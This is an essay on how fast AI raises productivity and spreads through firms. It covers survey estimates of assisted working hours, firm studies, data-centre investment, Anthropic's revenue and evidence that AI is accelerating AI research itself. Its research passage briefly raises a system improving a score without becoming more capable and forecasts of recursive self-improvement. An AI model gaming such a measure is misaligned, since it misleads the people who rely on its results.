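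Bick and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours. The range is wide because people reported their use in broad bands, such as "between 1 and 4 hours per day". The economists assumed that AI makes workers 25% more productive in the hours they use it, which was the median result of five randomised studies. This implies an overall productivity gain of between 0.125% and 0.875%. They cautioned that results from small experiments may not apply to the whole economy.

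The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | Share of hours assisted | Gain in each assisted hour | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, as first published | 0.5–3.5% | 25% | 0.125–0.875% |
| February–August 2025 | 2.0–8.1% | 25% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 6.3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Q2 2026, workers' own estimates | 6.3% | 34% | 2.2% |

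The last row uses workers' estimates of the hours they saved. The survey asks AI users how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without it. Their answers add up to 2.2% of all working hours, which is about 34% of 6.3%. This is close to the 33% in Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025), so workers' estimates of how much AI helps per hour have hardly changed. Most of the increase has come from workers using AI for more hours.

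Some of the apparent growth since 2024 comes from changes in measurement. In the corrected series, AI assisted 4.1% of hours in late 2024. Assuming AI raises productivity by 25% in the hours it assists, the overall gain rose from about 1.0% to 1.6% on a comparable basis. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite the original range of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points as evidence that adoption happens at human speed. The newer figure of 1.6% is about twice the top of that range, but still small for a technology that most working-age people use.

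These gains compare productivity with what it would be without AI, and they built up over several years. AI's contribution to growth in any one year depends on how much hg rises that year. Workers' reported time savings rose from 1.8% to 2.2% of hours in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which would add about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth if workers used all the saved time to produce more.

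Time saved with AI may not lead to more output, because a worker who finishes early can take a longer break or wait for a colleague who isn't using AI. In their 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues used a standard model of the economy to estimate that reported savings of 1.4% of hours could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2% of hours would raise it by about 1.7%.

People can also misjudge how much time they save. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly assigning each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is better evidence about the accuracy of self-reports than about how AI now affects programmers' speed.

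The survey could also miss large gains. Respondents report how long they spend "actively using" AI, but an agent can work for hours while its user does something else. If someone spends 5% of their week supervising agents, and each of those hours replaces four hours of ordinary work, then g is 300% and the gain is 15%. The highest answer for time saved is "more than 4 additional hours", so someone who saved five hours would give the same answer as someone who saved thirty. A small share of assisted hours limits the gain only while AI mostly helps people with work they do themselves.

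### Gains in tasks, firms and the whole economy

Many experiments find that AI makes workers more productive. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026), a summary of research that a British technology company paid for, cites a study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour. Less experienced staff gained most. In another study, professionals using AI finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster and did them better. In randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

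The gains get smaller at the level of a whole team or firm. The Productivity Institute reports that AI tools more than triple the amount of code developers write, while the amount of software they release rises by only 30%, because people still have to check, test and launch it. Simple arithmetic can reproduce this. If writing code takes a share c of the work on a release and becomes three times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

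1/(1 − c + c/3).

This equals 1.3 when c is about 35%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only about 53% until firms sped up the remaining work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor had a similar problem, because the rest of the factory worked as before. The Productivity Institute says only one in four organisations has changed how it works to make the most of AI.

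Some firms already seem to have gained from AI. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs. Firms that adopt AI may be more productive because they are better run, so the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. Their definition of AI includes older tools for analysing large datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of generative AI.

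Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that AI users saved about 3% of their time on average, but found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Workers could still have produced more in the same hours for the same pay, so the study is stronger evidence about the labour market than about output.

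### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise a country's GDP before anyone uses it, because building a data centre counts as investment. But GDP excludes imports, so if a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on imported equipment, the project directly adds only $3 billion to GDP.

The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of that year. That figure did not subtract imports, although much data-centre equipment comes from abroad, and it included a lot of software and equipment unrelated to AI. It also doesn't mean that growth would have been 92% lower without the investment, since some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses.

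Investment figures don't measure what people gain by using AI. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that this gain is not yet clear in the national productivity figures. The survey calculation implies a gain of roughly 1.6% in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, or a little under half a percentage point a year. American productivity growth has averaged around 2% a year since 2019 and often varies by more than half a point from one year to the next, so a gain of that size could be present without being obvious. The J-curve suggests that the figures may also be too low for now if firms are reorganising.

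Company accounts don't show a general gain either. Peck cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, in which revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Revenue per worker is an imperfect test, because a firm that becomes more efficient may pass the benefit to its customers by cutting prices.

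Executives who spoke to Peck mostly blamed the way their companies work. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had gained. Others said they would have to redesign whole processes. Banks, however, were holding back because they feared having to pay if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want.

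## Where AI differs from earlier software

Factory owners had to rearrange their factories themselves to make use of electric motors. An AI system can rewrite old programs, read contracts and draft training material, so it may be able to do part of the work of fitting itself into a firm. Forecasters disagree about how much this will speed up AI's spread.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay of April 2025 that AI would transform the economy over decades, though they didn't expect its abilities to stop improving. In AI as Normal Technology, they explain that many of the limits on AI come from habits, laws and institutions outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not replacing it are plain.

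On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a forecast much. The thesis can therefore be tested with data on how firms use AI, but not with news about AI's abilities. The surveys that found wide but shallow use are consistent with it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy, and an employer could hire more copies of a model it had already vetted. If AI could do the job, firms should find it easier to take on than a new employee.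 Patel suspected that the models lacked the important ability to learn on the job.

Amodei replied that companies take time to adopt even a product that works. A developer at a large company can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as easily as one at a start-up, but the large company adopts it many months later. Its lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and its executives have to justify the cost and plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He guessed that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or conceivably five.

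Amodei sells AI, so his caution about adoption is more informative than his optimism. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he said the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold. Start-ups and large firms can buy the same model, so the gap he described between them also counts against Patel's explanation.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI companies may soon automate their own research (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics,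 but it can't replace his video editor.

### AI that helps to install itself

The wholesaler moving to the cloud had to find undocumented links between its programs, rewrite old code and convert its data. AI agents can now do much of this. Amodei gave the example of a firm that has to rewrite an old code-checking program before it can use an AI programmer. The model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to.

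Suppose the wholesaler's move would take 24 months, with 15 for technical work and nine for contracts, approval and staff training. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the move takes 10.5 months, less than half as long. Even if the technical work were instant, the move would take nine months.

AI companies' staffing suggests that models can't yet handle integration alone. OpenAI employs "forward deployed engineers" who help customers put its models to use. Some have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. OpenAI would need these engineers less if its models could do their job.

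Integration also depends on how well managers run the firm. *Mind the Gap* (Bick and colleagues, 2026) compared Europe with the United States and found that AI adoption was closely related to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics reported in 2024 that firms with better management practices were more likely to use AI. Well-managed firms also tend to be larger, which may explain part of this pattern.

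Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found that productivity at American manufacturers fell at first after they adopted AI, especially at older businesses. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they don't show how firms would fare with today's agents, but they do suggest that a firm can become less productive by introducing AI badly. A model can draft a good plan for introducing AI, but managers still have to ask for it and follow it.

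### AI as a substitute worker

Most office software makes workers faster but leaves them in charge of the job. If an AI agent can take over a whole task, the firm may not have to redesign much of its work. For instance, a company that sends documents to an outside translator can send them to an AI instead. It still has to check the translations, but nobody has to move departments or learn a new program.

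AI developers already delegate some work on this scale. Patel cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, are far from typical users, and the company decides what counts as leading.

Patel's attempts to delegate work show why it is harder to substitute models for workers outside programming. He told Amodei that models did a "seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript. A human editor would learn his tastes over six months, but he had no similar way to help a model improve. He suggested that programming was unusual because the existing code records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei thought models might learn enough by reading more material before each task, and said programmers rarely complained about the problem.

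The comparison with hiring also leaves out the laws and customs that make it possible to employ people. Employers know how to check references, divide responsibility and dismiss someone who does bad work. They have much less experience doing this with AI agents, and banks that worry about paying for an agent's mistakes have a reason to wait even if the agent is usually right. AI can therefore replace a clearly specified task that a firm already outsources more easily than it can replace an employee who has to use judgement and answer for the result.

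### Improvement while firms adapt

Electric motors and cloud services also improved while firms were adopting them, but AI models change within months. A trial that fails in January may succeed in October simply because the model is better.

Rapid improvement can also be a reason to delay. Suppose connecting an agent to a firm's systems costs $1 million today but will cost $500,000 next year, because better models will do more of the work. The firm gains by waiting if the agent would save it $400,000 a year, but should start now if the agent would save it $600,000. Firms that must prove their systems are safe also have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes.

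Better models seem so far to have increased how intensively people use AI more than how many people use it. The share of American adults using generative AI has risen steadily, without the acceleration we would expect if better models quickly overcame people's reasons for not using it. People who already used agents, however, have given them long tasks much more often.

### What Anthropic's revenue shows

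Amodei's best evidence for fast diffusion is that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023. In documents for its planned stock-market listing, the company has since reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Tenfold annual growth requires about 78% a quarter, so growth fell from well above that rate to well below it. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow about 4.7-fold in a year. That is extraordinary for a company of its size, but close to the fivefold growth that Amodei had said could ruin a company planning for tenfold. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company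 does not expect comparable growth to continue. Companies routinely include such warnings, so the quarterly figures are better evidence of a slowdown.

Anthropic has also grown faster than its industry, so its revenue alone would overstate the spread of AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

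Revenue is better evidence of heavy use than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, because somebody has to pay for every large job. But it doesn't measure what buyers gain. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for the tokens they use. If an agent uses two million tokens instead of one million to get the same result, the customer's bill doubles. If Anthropic cuts its prices, its revenue can fall while its customers benefit. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

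Todd thinks the price of AI is more likely to understate than overstate its value, because competition from open models keeps prices down. That is plausible for customers who measure their results, but less so for firms that are still experimenting.

Anthropic's sales of $17 billion a quarter amount to $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of American GDP, although some of the customers are abroad. If every dollar spent on Claude saved its buyer three dollars of other costs, the net gain would be $136 billion a year. If it saved only one dollar, there would be no net gain, but Anthropic's revenue would be the same.

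### Effects before anyone else adopts it

A laboratory can use its own model for research without waiting for customers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, Retraction Watch reported that month. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

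Patel also cites an unreleased OpenAI model that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians can build on a proof even if they never use AI themselves. An adoption survey would have recorded no outside users for the model, although the model had already changed what mathematicians know.

Patel argues that this kind of ability matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts and questions, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can produce them. AI companies mostly need methods that train better models, and they can measure whether a method does. A tireless system that combines known ideas and tests thousands of them could be very useful there. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing what to measure is most of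 the work, because a system can improve a score without becoming more capable in general.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. This result supports the view that people still have to choose the direction of research. The rejections are weaker evidence against AI's value inside a company, where a small improvement in training can be useful even if it wouldn't make a good paper.

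The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

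The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central argument.

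Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. The difference matters for the unlock argument because a single jump and a lasting acceleration have very different consequences a few years later.

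Doubling a laboratory's progress requires AI to speed up its researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute contributes growth at rate c and methods at rate a, total progress can double without extra compute only if methods improve

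2 + c/a

times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times if c is half of a, and three times if they are equal. Better methods in turn require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about six to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

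These results are sensitive to METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 2.6 to 3.2 before the final adjustment. Faster coding can't produce a tenfold speed-up on its own, because the rest of the work limits the gain, as it does for software releases. In one example from a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, engineers spend half their time on other work, so faster coding can at most double their speed. A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to help choose experiments and interpret results.

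People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about how soon it will matter. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual, though he allowed for very fast growth. He now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

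Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that recursive self-improvement could be a discontinuity, in which case his framework would no longer apply. But he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both can be true, because a laboratory can rapidly improve its models while most employers are still deciding how to use older ones.

### One unlock, three routes

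Suppose a company builds a model that reliably finds and corrects its own mistakes, so that it can finish a month-long office project without supervision. The delays below are assumptions, loosely based on recent model releases and on how firms adopted cloud services.

| Route | Delays after the model is ready | In regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer update | Two months for safety tests and government review, one to add servers and release it | Month 3 |
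| Large firm | Three months until release, four for legal and security approval, three for a trial, six to connect its systems, twelve to retrain staff and redesign work | Month 28 |
| Laboratory's own research | Two weeks for internal tests | Middle of month 1 |

In month 3, hundreds of millions of people get the new model in an app they already use. Access changes abruptly, but many of these people use a chatbot for short questions and have no month-long project to give the model. A few freelancers and small businesses may benefit greatly and immediately, since they can decide alone and have little to reorganise.

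The large firm gets access in the same month but needs another 25 months to benefit fully. If AI connects the firm's systems in one month instead of six, the firm finishes in month 23. To finish much sooner, it would have to speed up its approvals, retraining and redesign. As with factory motors, firms will start at different times, so the national gain would be more gradual.

The laboratory starts using the model before anyone outside can buy it. If the model doubles the speed of research, the laboratory will have done 5.5 months' work at the old pace by month 3, and about 55 months' work by month 28. At 1.4 times the old speed, it will have done about 39 months' work by month 28. These figures assume a constant speed-up and enough computing power for the laboratory's experiments. By the time the large firm has reorganised around the original model, that model may be several generations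 out of date.

The same new capability therefore supports different forecasts for access, productivity and AI progress. Access will jump suddenly if the company can deliver the model through an existing product. National productivity need not jump with it, because that would require many firms to reorganise at about the same time. AI's abilities could improve faster even if hardly any firms adopted the model, so slow adoption elsewhere is not evidence against faster AI progress.

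Even if a laboratory improves its models very quickly, many of their effects will depend on other organisations. Amodei expects AI to help cure diseases, but somebody still has to test, approve and manufacture each drug. He notes that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach people, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after half a century with a vaccine. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should work on such bottlenecks, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. A new proof or a better training method needs no clinical trial, so mathematics and AI research could change years before medicine does.
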